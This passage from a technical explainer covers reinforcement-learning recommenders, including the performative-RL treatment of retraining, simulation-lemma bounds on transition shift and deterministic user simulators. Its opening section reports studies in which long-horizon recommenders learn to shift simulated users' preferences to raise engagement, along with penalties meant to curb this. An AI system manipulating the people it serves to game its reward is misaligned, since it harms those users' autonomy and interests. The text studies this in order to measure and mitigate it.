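Another approach lets the system plan ahead but penalizes it for changing users. Carroll and colleagues train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a policy that nobody has deployed yet. They compare the predicted preferences with users' initial preferences and with those users would develop if they saw random recommendations, which stand in for how people would change without a recommender.

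For each of the two reference points, a score measures how engaging the items a user chose would have been to someone with the reference preferences. A low score means that the items suit only the user's changed preferences. Penalised training maximises the sum of actual engagement and the two reference scores.

| Policy | Actual engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under random-feed preferences |
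|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got 31 percent more engagement than the short-horizon one, from items that would have had no value to the same users under their initial preferences. The short-horizon policy also changed users' preferences, but less. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon policy cut its engagement by 30 percent, to below that of the short-horizon policy. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few platforms would consider a 30 percent drop in engagement slight.

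Those figures come from training and scoring with the simulator's true rules, which no platform would have. When Carroll and colleagues trained policies on the learned model instead, the penalty still raised the sum of the three scores, from 3.36 to 15.52. However, the learned model's estimate of the unpenalised policy's sum was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Its estimates ranked the policies correctly, so an operator could use them to choose between policies, but could not rely on them to decide whether a policy is safe enough to deploy.

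All of these users were also simulated. Carroll and colleagues made users with certain preferences more predictable to give a long-horizon system an incentive to push users towards those preferences. They acknowledge that real settings may lack this property.

The penalty may also give a recommender an incentive to keep users' preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from removing its incentive to change them. An incentive to preserve preferences is often worse, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently, but whose recommender relies on an old model of their preferences and keeps showing them very little political content. Comparing against a random feed reduces this problem, but a random feed influences people too.

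### Evidence from real users

The best evidence that a feed can change its users comes from a 2023 experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The study involved nearly 5,000 users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction.

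Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that people on the algorithmic feed had started to follow conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. This may be why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the algorithm off for people who had long used it, found no political effects. Self-reported party allegiance did not change in the X experiment.

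A recommender's state would normally include the list of accounts a user follows. Someone who has followed new accounts is therefore in a new state, and may read different things from then on even if the transition probabilities stay the same. The change in opinions is better evidence of a transition shift, because it could alter how a person responds to the same post with the same follow list. The experiment compared two feeds, so it provides evidence about whether a feed can change its users. It did not test whether X's algorithm had learned to change them because doing so increased its reward.

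*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment on another platform, which studied a temporary content-moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from their new behaviour, and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. The users' transition probabilities may not have changed at all. The recommender may have learned tastes that its users already had, in which case the lasting change was in its policy.

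None of this settles whether recommenders in use today have learned to shift users' preferences to increase reward. Showing that they have would require evidence that the policy chose items because of their effect on users, and so far all the clear demonstrations of this are in simulation.

### Retraining on users who respond

Most platforms retrain their recommenders on recent data. If users respond to the policy, each retraining changes the data for the next one. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study this loop without modelling preferences. They write the transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π as functions of the deployed policy π.

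A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environment that the first policy creates. Retraining in that environment would therefore not improve on it. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most reward when each policy is evaluated in its own resulting environment.

In the invented example, suppose the probability of staying after B is 0.97 − 0.17x, where x is the share of the platform's recommendations that are B. The platform begins by showing only A, apart from a few trial showings of B that give a reliable estimate of 0.97. This makes B the better item, so the retrained policy shows only B. The probability of staying after B then falls to 0.80, and the next retraining goes back to A. Once the platform stops showing B, the probability recovers to 0.97. The platform therefore alternates between all A and all B indefinitely, even though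 every retraining is correct for the data it uses.

A stable policy exists between these extremes. The two items are equally good when the probability of staying after B is about 0.96547, which the formula gives when x is about 0.027. A policy that shows B 2.7 percent of the time therefore creates an environment in which no other policy does better. Full retraining won't reach this policy, because it switches to all B when the share of B is slightly lower and to all A when the share is slightly higher.

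Smaller steps help. If each retraining moved the policy only one hundredth of the way towards the one that looked best, the share of B would climb and then fluctuate between about 2.6 and 3.6 percent.

Gradual changes in users' behaviour do less to help retraining converge. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) analyses environments that depend partly on their previous state, and shows that repeated retraining can converge under conditions similar to those for an immediate response. Without such conditions, the cycle can persist. If the staying probability in the example moved only a tenth of the way to its new level each round, the platform would settle into a repeating cycle of one round of B followed by 15 rounds of A.

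Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges under two conditions. One is that rewards and transition probabilities respond smoothly, so that a small change in how often the system takes each action in each state changes them by at most a proportionate amount. These proportions are ε_r for rewards and ε_p for transitions. The other is that the training objective includes a penalty on concentrating heavily on a few states and actions, with a strength λ that satisfies

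λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)^4

where S is the number of states. The penalty keeps a small change in the estimates from flipping the policy from one extreme to the other. The process then converges to a policy that is stable for the penalised objective, and only approximately stable for the original one.

The condition is severe for a system that plans far ahead. With γ at 0.95, dividing by (1 − γ)^4 multiplies the required penalty by 160,000. Unless users barely respond to the policy, a penalty that strong would far outweigh the rewards. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker penalties may work in practice. Mandal and colleagues also ran a grid world in which one agent retrained repeatedly while others responded to it. Retraining failed to converge when the others responded too strongly, and with a milder response it converged only if the penalty was large enough.

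Convergence to a stable policy doesn't mean the policy is good. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. When the policy chooses *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*. Always choosing *b* is stable and gives a reward of ½ per step. Choosing *a* a quarter of the time gives an average of ½ + ε/8, because choosing *a* occasionally raises the reward for *b*. In the invented example, the stable mix is worth exactly as much as showing only A, and the best mix, with about 1.3 percent B, is worth only about 0.04 percent more.

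*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches directly for the optimal policy. The algorithm estimates how a small change in the deployed policy affects its value, including the effect of the environment's response. Its guarantee requires a smooth response, regular visits to every state and a penalty strong enough to outweigh the response. On a real platform, each estimate would require deploying slightly different policies and waiting for users to adapt.

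A recommender can also draw a policy at random at the start of each session. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that such mixtures can always reach a weak form of stability, however abruptly the environment responds. This form weights possible improvements by how often the deployed policies visit each state, so it can miss a better policy that depends on states they rarely reach. Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount. If transition probabilities can vary only within a limited range, a mixture can come close to full stability, but some gap may remain however long training continues.

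Drawing an all-B policy for 2.7 percent of sessions would not reproduce the stable policy in the example, because Mandal assumes that the environment responds to whichever policy was drawn. Users in an all-A session would then stay after B with probability 0.97, so B would look better again.

### Feedback loops and diversity

Researchers have used several simulations to study how retraining affects the variety of things people consume. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, and simulates two further years with eight kinds of recommender that retrain every month. At each choice, a simulated user takes a recommended item with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses without the recommender. The paper reports simulations with η set to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

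The study measures diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. At the end of the Last.fm simulation, users with higher adoption rates had more diverse consumption. On Amazon, the effect was weaker and varied by recommender. But in both datasets, each user's consumption became less diverse over the two years at every adoption rate.

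Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop. This is doubtful because one of the adoption rates in their design was zero, and recommendations cannot narrow the choices of users who never take them. The rule for unaided choices is a more likely cause. It draws 40 percent of the candidate items from the user's own favourites and another 40 percent from items that are popular overall, so it reinforces past choices even without a recommender.

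Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence of what recommenders do, at least in this simulation. On Amazon, full adoption concentrated total demand on fewer items. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two users' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, where users had far less in common to begin with, overlap rose by 15 percent at most.

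These simulated users follow fixed rules, so concentration doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) similarly distinguishes feedback loops that shift preferences from biases in the data, which can appear even when preferences stay the same. But in the simulation of Barlacchi and colleagues, transitions could still shift from the perspective of a recommender that models one user at a time. Recommendations to other people change which items are popular, and popularity affects what a user chooses without a recommendation. Two users with identical histories, a year apart, would then make different choices because of what the system had shown to everyone else.

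## How much can a shift in transitions cost a policy?

In the retraining example, items A and B were equally good when the probability of staying after B was about 0.9655. That figure comes from the values of the two items, which also show how much a policy loses when the probability changes.

### The value of each item

Let V be the value of always showing the same item to an engaged user. The item earns its reward r at once. With probability p the user stays, and the system is then where it started, one step later, so its future is again worth V but discounted by γ. A user who leaves is worth nothing. Therefore

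V = r + γpV, which gives V = r / (1 − γp)

Item A is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 14.5. In period one, B is worth 1.2 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.97) = 15.3, so a system trained in that period learns to show B. In period two, B is worth only 1.2 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.80) = 5.0, while A is still worth 14.5. A policy that mixes the two items has a value between theirs, so it can't beat showing only the better item.

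B earns as much per showing as before. The whole loss comes from the system showing the item to a user fewer times. The expected number of showings, with later ones discounted, is 1 / (1 − γp), and it falls from 12.7 to 4.2.

### Two kinds of loss

The shift has lowered the value of the policy that always shows B by 10.3 points, from 15.3 to 5.0, which an operator would notice as a fall in revenue. The policy is now 9.5 points worse than the best one available after the shift, which is to show A. Retraining could recover at most those 9.5 points.

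Either loss can occur without the other. Suppose that users become more likely to leave on a holiday, and the probability of staying falls from 0.98 to 0.90 after A and from 0.97 to 0.89 after B. The value of showing B then falls from 15.3 to 7.8, but the value of showing A is only 6.9. The policy of showing B has lost about half its value but is still the best one, so retraining would not improve it. Now suppose instead that users stop leaving after A, while their behavior after B stays the same as in period one. The policy of showing B keeps its original value, so monitoring its results would not reveal a problem, but that value is now 4.7 points lower than the value of showing A.

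The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* contain a decomposition that connects the two losses. If training found the best policy for the old environment, that policy's shortfall in the new one is the sum of three terms:

- the fall in the old policy's own value, which is 10.3 in the example
- the rise in the value of the policy that is now best, which is 0 because nothing about A changed
- minus the old policy's lead over that other policy during training, which was 0.8

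The total is 9.5. Since the lead can't be negative, the shortfall is at most twice the largest change in any policy's value. In *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson derives the same factor of two for policies trained on an estimated model. The shortfall can exceed the policy's own fall in value if the alternative also improves. If users stopped leaving after A in period two, A would be worth 20 and the shortfall would be 15.

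The shortfall also has an exact formula, the performance difference lemma, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves. It adds up the better policy's gain over the worse one at each step. In period two, showing A once and then returning to B is worth 1 + 0.95 × 0.98 × 5.0 = 5.655, a gain of 0.655 over showing B throughout. A policy that always shows A makes this gain 14.5 times, counting later steps at a discount, so the shortfall is again 0.655 × 14.5 = 9.5.

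Both losses concern the reward a fixed policy collects from one user. Regret instead adds up the losses of a system that keeps learning.

### The best item changes at a point

B is the better item only if 1.2 / (1 − 0.95p) exceeds 14.5, which requires p > 0.9655. As p falls below this threshold, the value of B changes smoothly, but the best action switches from B to A.

| Probability of staying after B | Value of showing B | Fall since period one | Shortfall against showing A |
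|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 15.3 | 0 | none |
| 0.96 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 (6%) |
| 0.95 | 12.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 (15%) |
| 0.90 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.2 (43%) |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 9.5 (66%) |

A fall of one percentage point, from 0.97 to 0.96, makes B the wrong choice, but choosing B then loses only about 6 percent. A retrained policy that recommends different items from the old one is therefore weak evidence that the shift caused a large loss, because the old items may have been only slightly better before the shift.

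The table also shows that the first few points of the fall lower the value the most. For item B, the derivative of the value with respect to p is γr / (1 − γp)². At p = 0.97 this is 185, so a fall of one percentage point lowers the value by roughly 1.85. At 0.80 the next point lowers it by only about 0.20, because most users leave soon anyway. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (Kern, Simroth and Zähle, 2019) defines a kind of derivative of the optimal value with respect to the transition probabilities, to judge which simplifications of a model are harmless, and applies it to problems in inventory control and finance.

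A derivative like this is reliable only for small shifts. Extending the slope at 0.97 over all 17 points would give a predicted loss of 31, about twice B's original value.

### The simulation lemma

Real systems have far too many states for a calculation like this, but the simulation lemma gives a general bound on how much a policy's value can differ between two environments with similar transition probabilities. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma to determine how often an agent exploring an unknown environment has to visit a state before its estimates there are good enough to plan with.

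Their version requires every transition probability to be within α of its true value, where α depends on the number of states and how far ahead the agent plans. This α is also proportional to the square of the permitted error in value, so halving that error requires estimating the probabilities four times as accurately. Later versions are simpler and use one measure of error for the whole distribution over next states.

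The modern derivation begins with an exact identity. Take a fixed policy, and let V be its value under the old transition probabilities P and V′ its value under the new ones P′. The value of a state is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the rewards depend only on the state and action, they cancel when we subtract one value from the other. For a policy that takes action a in state s, this leaves

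V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − γ Σ P′(s'|s,a) V′(s')

where both sums run over the possible next states s'. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P′(s'|s,a) V(s') splits the difference into two parts:

V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P′(s'|s,a)] V(s') + γ Σ P′(s'|s,a) [V(s') − V′(s')]

The first part is the cost of following the new transitions for one step and the old ones from then on. The second part is the original difference again, one step later and discounted. Substituting the whole equation into its own last term, over and over, leaves only terms of the first kind:

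V(s₀) − V′(s₀) = Σ d′(s,a) · γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P′(s'|s,a)] V(s')

Here s₀ is the starting state, the outer sum runs over all state-action pairs, and d′(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s under the new transitions. The total loss is the loss the shift causes at each visit, added up over all visits.

In the example, the loss per visit is 0.95 × (0.97 − 0.80) × 15.29 = 2.47. The policy shows B to an engaged user 4.17 times in period two, with later showings discounted. Multiplying the two gives 10.3, which equals the loss found above.

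If the user's response also sets the reward, as a click does, the expected reward changes too. The version in *Certainty Equivalence* adds that change as a term at each visit.

### From the identity to a bound

An operator rarely knows the visits or the values in the identity, but can replace both with their maximums. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the old and new distributions over next states, for any state and action. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For item B, this distance is 0.17 because the probability of staying falls by that much.

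If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a state's value is at most R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max / (1 − γ). A shift of size ε moves at most ε of the probability from the best next state to the worst. Each visit therefore lowers the expected return by at most γεR_max / (1 − γ), which is where the first factor of 1 / (1 − γ) comes from.

The second factor comes from the number of visits. Every step is a visit to some state, so the discounted visits always add up to 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which is 1 / (1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives

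|V − V′| ≤ γεR_max / (1 − γ)²

In the example, this bound is 0.95 × 0.17 × 1.2 / 0.05² = 77.5. The true loss was 10.3, and no policy could lose 77.5 because none can be worth more than 1.2 / 0.05 = 24. Some texts give an even larger bound. The proof in *Reinforcement Learning* measures the shift by summing the absolute differences in probability without halving the sum, which gives twice the total variation distance and a bound of 155 in the example.

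The bound is useful only for small shifts. It exceeds the largest possible value whenever ε is above (1 − γ) / γ, which is about 5 percentage points when γ is 0.95 and about 1 percentage point when γ is 0.99.

### Why the worst case is so far from the truth

The bound is about 7.5 times the true loss in the example. Most of the excess comes from assuming that the shift can cause a loss in all 20 discounted visits, when the system shows B in only 4.17 of them. In the other 15.83, the user has already left and can't leave again. The rest comes from valuing each departing user at 24 instead of 15.3.

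A shift doesn't reduce a policy's return if it affects only states the policy never reaches or actions it never takes. Suppose the designer had made the system plan further ahead by setting γ to 0.99. In period one, showing A would then be worth 33.6 and showing B 30.2, so the trained policy would show A and the change in B wouldn't affect it. The bound would rise to 2,020, even though the actual loss would fall to zero.

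Because ε is defined as the largest shift over all states and items, a single obscure video to which users now respond differently can set the bound for an entire platform with a large catalogue. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends judging a simulator by its errors in the states and actions that relevant policies visit, with more weight on those they visit often.

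It is easy to weight the shift by the wrong policy's visits. If the old policy showed B once in a hundred steps, the average shift weighted by its visits would be 0.0017, which looks harmless, but a new policy that always shows B would face the full 0.17. Dann and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm selects policies that exploit such errors, because a policy looks good in the simulator when it relies on transitions that look better there than they are. A model that is 99 percent accurate on average can therefore still produce a bad policy.

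The identity requires the policy's visits in the new environment, which nobody has observed before deployment. We can swap the roles of the two environments and use the old visits, but then we need the new values, which are also unknown. With either form, we can't compute the loss from old logs alone.

A policy also loses no value if a shift only moves users between states of equal value. Dann and colleagues give the example of an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that left out the static would predict the next picture badly but give the right value for every policy that ignores the television.

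The values in the identity are those of the policy in use, and a policy that reacts to irrelevant details can have very different values in states that ought to be equivalent. Wibowo and colleagues recomputed results for robot-control policies tested with moving video backgrounds, which they classify as a transition shift. With the harder backgrounds, the success rate fell from 86 to 56 percent for a method called PIE-G and from 90 to 1.2 percent for another called VRL3. The backgrounds were irrelevant to the task, so VRL3 had presumably learned to depend on how the scene looked.

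### Tighter bounds

Lobel and Parr (2024) improve the bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* without requiring more information. They point out that the usual proof allows the new transitions to misplace another share ε of the probability at every step. If ε is 0.17, six steps would misplace 102 percent of all users, which is impossible.

They keep track of the overlap between the two environments instead, meaning the probability that both give to the same states. At least a share 1 − ε of this overlap survives each step. After six steps, the overlap in the example is still at least 0.83⁶, or 33 percent, so at most 67 percent of the probability can be in the wrong place. Adding this up over all steps gives

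|V − V′| ≤ R_max × [1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))]

In the example, the new bound is 18.3, which is well above the true loss of 10.3 but below the maximum value of 24. The improvement is modest for small shifts, because the old formula is the straight-line approximation to the new one. When the probability of staying after B falls from 0.97 to 0.96, the old bound is 4.6, the new one is 3.8 and the true loss is 1.7.

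No formula based only on γ, ε and R_max can give a tighter bound. Lobel and Parr prove this with a pair of environments much like the invented example. In one, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, and in the other it drops out with probability ε at each step. If B's users never left in period one and left with probability 0.17 in period two, the loss would be exactly 18.3. If the probability of staying instead fell by the same 17 points from 0.97, the loss would be 10.3, and from 0.50 it would be 0.5. A bound based only on the size of the shift has to allow for the largest of these losses.

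A tighter bound therefore requires more knowledge of the environment. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses the variance of the next state's value instead of its largest possible value. If the likely next states have similar values, the variance is small, and so is the bound on how much value the policy can lose from a shift between them.

Discounting can also be a poor fit for a recommender whose goal is the highest total reward before the user exits. Without discounting, γ equals 1 and both formulas divide by zero. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) proves a simulation lemma for undiscounted problems that end. The lemma requires an extra condition on the two sets of transition probabilities, which ensures that a policy certain to finish under one is also certain to finish under the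 other. Some such condition is necessary because, if the probability of leaving after B fell from 0.03 to 0, the undiscounted value of B would rise from 40 to infinity even though ε would be only 0.03.

### Losses and gains in experiments

In experiments on simulated robots, the loss in return varies widely. Wibowo and colleagues recomputed results for a running robot and found that random noise on its actions with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the return by 34 percent. Raising the standard deviation to 0.15 increased the loss to 47 percent, so the loss grew a little less than in proportion to the noise. Item B shows the same flattening, but two noise levels on one robot are far too few to establish a pattern.

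Replacing the whole robot arm caused a much larger loss. Seven methods trained on one model of arm and tested on two others lost 75 to 84 percent of their return. The new arms also looked different, so the change in transitions wasn't the only cause.

The loss in performance also depends on how far conditions move from those in training. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues varied physical parameters in six simulated control tasks, which changed the transition probabilities but not the goal. Standard algorithms trained on a range of parameters performed fairly well on new values inside that range and less well outside it.

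Some shifts raise a policy's value. If the probability of staying after B rose from 0.97 to 0.98, B's value would rise from 15.3 to 17.4 without retraining. The simulation lemma covers such gains too, because it limits only the size of the change. The identity also gives the direction, and shows that a policy gains if the shift moves users towards states that are worth more under that policy.

Experimental evidence of gains is weaker. In one of the driving tests that Wibowo and colleagues examined, a method called SVEA scored about 8 percent higher in altered weather than in training. The gain may not be real, because they estimated the training score from a published graph. They also count the weather as a change in starting conditions, not in transitions.

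## Why are recommenders often trained on deterministic transitions?

Developers who use reinforcement learning for recommendations often train the policy on simulated users, many of whom respond the same way every time they see the same item in the same state. Real users' responses vary, so the policy can face a transition shift on its first day in use, even if its users haven't changed.

### The trouble with learning from live users

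Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so an untrained recommender makes many errors. In *KuaiSim*, a paper presenting a simulator of a short-video platform, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that an untrained policy gives users a bad experience, and that their reactions then make poor training data. The errors could also continue for a long time. In a small test of *RecoMind* with 100 simulated users, a network trained from scratch still performed worse after 500,000 training iterations than a network built on the platform's existing prediction model did at the start.

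Platforms do experiment on users a little. For the public dataset KuaiRand, Kuaishou sometimes replaced one video in a user's recommendations with one drawn at random from 7,583. According to the appendix to *KuaiSim*, this produced 1,186,059 random showings to 27,285 users, or about 43 each. Xue and colleagues measured how responses vary by hour and date in a sample with the same totals. The platform's recommender therefore probably didn't choose the videos in their sample, which would remove one doubt about their measurements.

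Even so, each user saw only 0.6 percent of the videos this way. One random video in an otherwise ordinary feed is also weak evidence of how people would respond to a whole session chosen by a new policy. Developers therefore often fit a world model to the logs and train the policy inside it.

### From a log to a table of responses

*DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure before proposing an improvement. The log is like a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty. In the training data, users had responded to 0.7 percent of the possible user-item pairs in KuaiRand and 16 percent in KuaiRec. A predictive model called DeepFM learns from the filled cells and predicts a response for the rest. The response is a number, such as a rating or a measure of watching time, and also serves as the reward.

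The policy then trains on simulated users. When it recommends item a to a user in state s, it reads the response r from the table, which developers commonly freeze during training. A component called the state tracker computes the next state:

s' = f(s, a, r)

In DARLR, f is a transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, and it uses a window of three, five or ten recent steps.

The state tracker isn't what makes the transitions deterministic. Once a real user has clicked, adding the click to their history involves no chance either. The chance lies in whether they click. If users respond at random, the probability of reaching s' is the total probability of the responses that lead there:

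P(s'|s,a) = Σ P(r|s,a), summed over every r for which f(s,a,r) = s'

A frozen table has only one response for each user and item, so one next state has probability 1 and every other has probability 0. The user who starts each session and the items the policy tries are still random, but the user's behaviour is not.

DARLR updates the table at each recommendation. A second learning agent selects a set of reference users, who should resemble the current user but differ from one another, and the average of the predictions for these users replaces the original prediction. This makes the table more accurate, but an average is still a single number, not a draw from the possible responses. The number can vary a little between visits because the agent may select different reference users, but that variation comes from the method, not the user. An earlier method, DORL, estimates the variance of each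 prediction, but uses it to penalise uncertain items, not to sample responses.

KuaiRec's test table, like the training table, is deterministic because it holds only one response for each user and video. Tests on it therefore could not show how well DARLR works for users whose responses to the same video vary. The tests used 1,411 users who had responded to 99.6 percent of 3,327 videos, so nearly every recommendation had a real response. DARLR earned a total reward of 35.2 per session, close to the 36.7 of a policy trained on the true responses. This is good evidence that DARLR predicts recorded responses well.

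### Where the randomness is lost

Averaging is only one of the ways in which a simulator can lose randomness.

| Simplification | Example | Real events it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Using the mean response | DARLR's table | A chance click, or a skip of a video that the user would normally watch |
| Using the most likely response | RecoMind's simulator, which turns probabilities into yes or no | Most unlikely events, including sudden departures |
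| Replaying the one response in the log | The KuaiRec test | The same person responding differently on another day, perhaps because the phone rang |
| Ending sessions by a fixed rule | DARLR's sessions, which end when a category recurs within four items, or after 30 items | Boredom that sets in sooner for some people than for others, or a bus arriving |
| Keeping user features constant | DARLR's description of each user | Tiredness, a change of mood or a new interest |

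Because of the fixed ending rule, all twelve methods that Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared kept every simulated user for exactly 30 recommendations on two of DARLR's four datasets, however poor the recommendations were. These two datasets contain ratings of shopping items and music.

Using the mean response gives the correct immediate reward on average, which is enough for a recommender that doesn't plan ahead, but it produces the wrong next state. If users click on an item 10 percent of the time, the state tracker receives a tenth of a click, which never occurs in a real history. The total variation distance between the simulated and real transitions is then 1, the largest possible, although a tracker may treat a tenth of a click much like no click.

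Using the most likely response leads to a state that real users do reach, so the distance is one minus the true probability of that state. In the invented example, a simulated user who sees B always stays, so the distance is 0.03 in period one and 0.20 in period two. The simulator is identical in both periods, and refitting it to new logs would not reveal that users had become much more likely to leave. Even the smaller error adds up over a session. In period one, only 40 percent of real users would remain after 30 showings of B, while every simulated user would.

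### Simulators that keep some randomness

KuaiSim draws users' responses at random. A neural network trained on KuaiRand predicts the probability of each kind of response, such as a click, a like or a comment. The simulator lowers these probabilities for items that resemble others in the same list, and then draws the responses.

However, users leave according to a fixed rule. Each user starts with a stock of patience, which runs down faster after poor recommendations, and the session ends when it falls below a threshold. Chance affects when a user leaves only through the user's responses, so outside interruptions never end a session. The simulator then draws the number of days until the user returns from a geometric distribution, in which the probability of returning on day d is (1 − p)^(d−1) · p. The daily probability p depends on the user and on how well the session went.

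Zhao, Liu and colleagues tuned this module to fit the return times in the log, so the fit isn't an independent check. For clicks, they report an AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.673 to 0.693 for four other simulators they rebuilt on the same data. AUC depends only on how a model ranks its predictions. Halving every click probability would leave it unchanged, so a simulator with a good AUC could still produce far too few clicks.

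*RecoMind* builds its simulator from the platform's existing prediction model, trained on 700 million sessions. The model predicts the probability that a user will watch, save or hide a video, or exit. The simulator assumes that the user takes every action whose probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and ends the session if exit is one of them. It could sample from the probabilities to make transitions random, but it uses only the thresholded results to update the state.

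RecoMind also had the strongest check against real behaviour, a live trial with 40 million users. The baseline policy picked the video with the highest immediate chance of being saved.

| Gain over the baseline | In simulation | In the live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| Watched for at least 10 seconds | 9.1% | 15.8% |
| Videos saved | 4.8% | 3.7% |

The simulator predicted the direction of each gain but not its size. The trial shows that training on deterministic transitions can produce a useful policy, but not whether random transitions would have produced a better one. RecoMind's discount factor of 0.75 may also have helped. It gives a reward ten steps ahead only about 6 percent of its full weight, so the system depends less on predicting departures correctly.

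Even a simulator built on a language model can be largely deterministic. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes each user by three numbers, for mental energy, emotional satisfaction and how well the content fits the user's self-image. Fixed formulas update these numbers after each item. A small, fast policy then picks the action with the highest score, and the simulator calls the language model only when needed, for example when the fast policy isn't confident. Unlike DARLR's model, this one includes fatigue, but much of the time the same history will lead to the same next step.

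In a comparison of 500 simulated users with 500 people on the same interface, the simulated users clicked 29.6 percent of the time and the people 30.0 percent. A population would average 30 percent if everyone clicked 30 percent of the time, or if 30 percent of users always clicked and the rest never did. In the second case, each user's behavior is deterministic. In a replay of film-rating logs, PsyBer-Agent chose the same action as the real user only 27.5 percent of the time, the highest rate among five simulators. Zhang, Shen and colleagues say their results don't establish that PsyBer-Agent can predict which recommender would win a live trial.

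### Random, but in the wrong proportions

A simulator can be random and still have the wrong distribution. *Mirroring Users* (2025) defines a user simulator as a probability for each action the user could take, and sets the goal of matching the distribution of real behaviour. This is hard partly because responses are correlated. The appendix to *KuaiSim* reports that 99.6 percent of long views in KuaiRand were also clicks. A simulator that sampled clicks and long views independently would produce many long views without a click, even if the frequency of each was right.

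Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, found that clicks in KuaiSim varied little across users, while likes depended more on individual preferences. A policy can't learn much about which videos to show which users when everyone clicks with nearly the same probabilities. They also changed the rule for when users leave, so that a list with no positive response uses up more of the user's patience than a list with at least one. Under their more lenient setting, several methods reached the 48-step maximum, so session length no longer distinguished between them.

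Departures may be especially hard for language models to imitate. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between customers of a matchmaking service and an automated sales agent. Given the beginning of a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. Among customers who eventually didn't buy, 25.1 percent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced its average bias, but mostly by making eventual buyers seem less interested than they were.

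This error comes from a sales chat, but one of the same size would matter in a recommender. If a simulator of period two let users leave at random after B, but with probability 0.11 instead of 0.20, it would estimate B's value as 7.8 when the true value is 5.0.

More capable language models won't necessarily fix this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on tasks involving an AI agent. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not always simulate people more accurately.

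### The case for deterministic simulators

Deterministic users are easier to learn from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process*, explain why. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A common way to learn it is to compare the current estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. With a random user, that target is

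r + γV(s') = Q(s,a) + Δ

where Δ is the user's contribution of luck. A user may skip an attractive video because something else caught their attention, for example, and the learner may then wrongly mark the video down. With a deterministic user, Δ is zero and a single visit is enough to find the response. If users click at random with probability 0.10, it takes about 900 showings to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point.

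*RecoMind* reports that training improved steadily when the reward was the predicted probability of a response, but made no progress in 500,000 samples when the reward was 0 or 1. The paper attributes the failure to noise, but even without noise, a policy would learn little from a reward that is nearly always 0.

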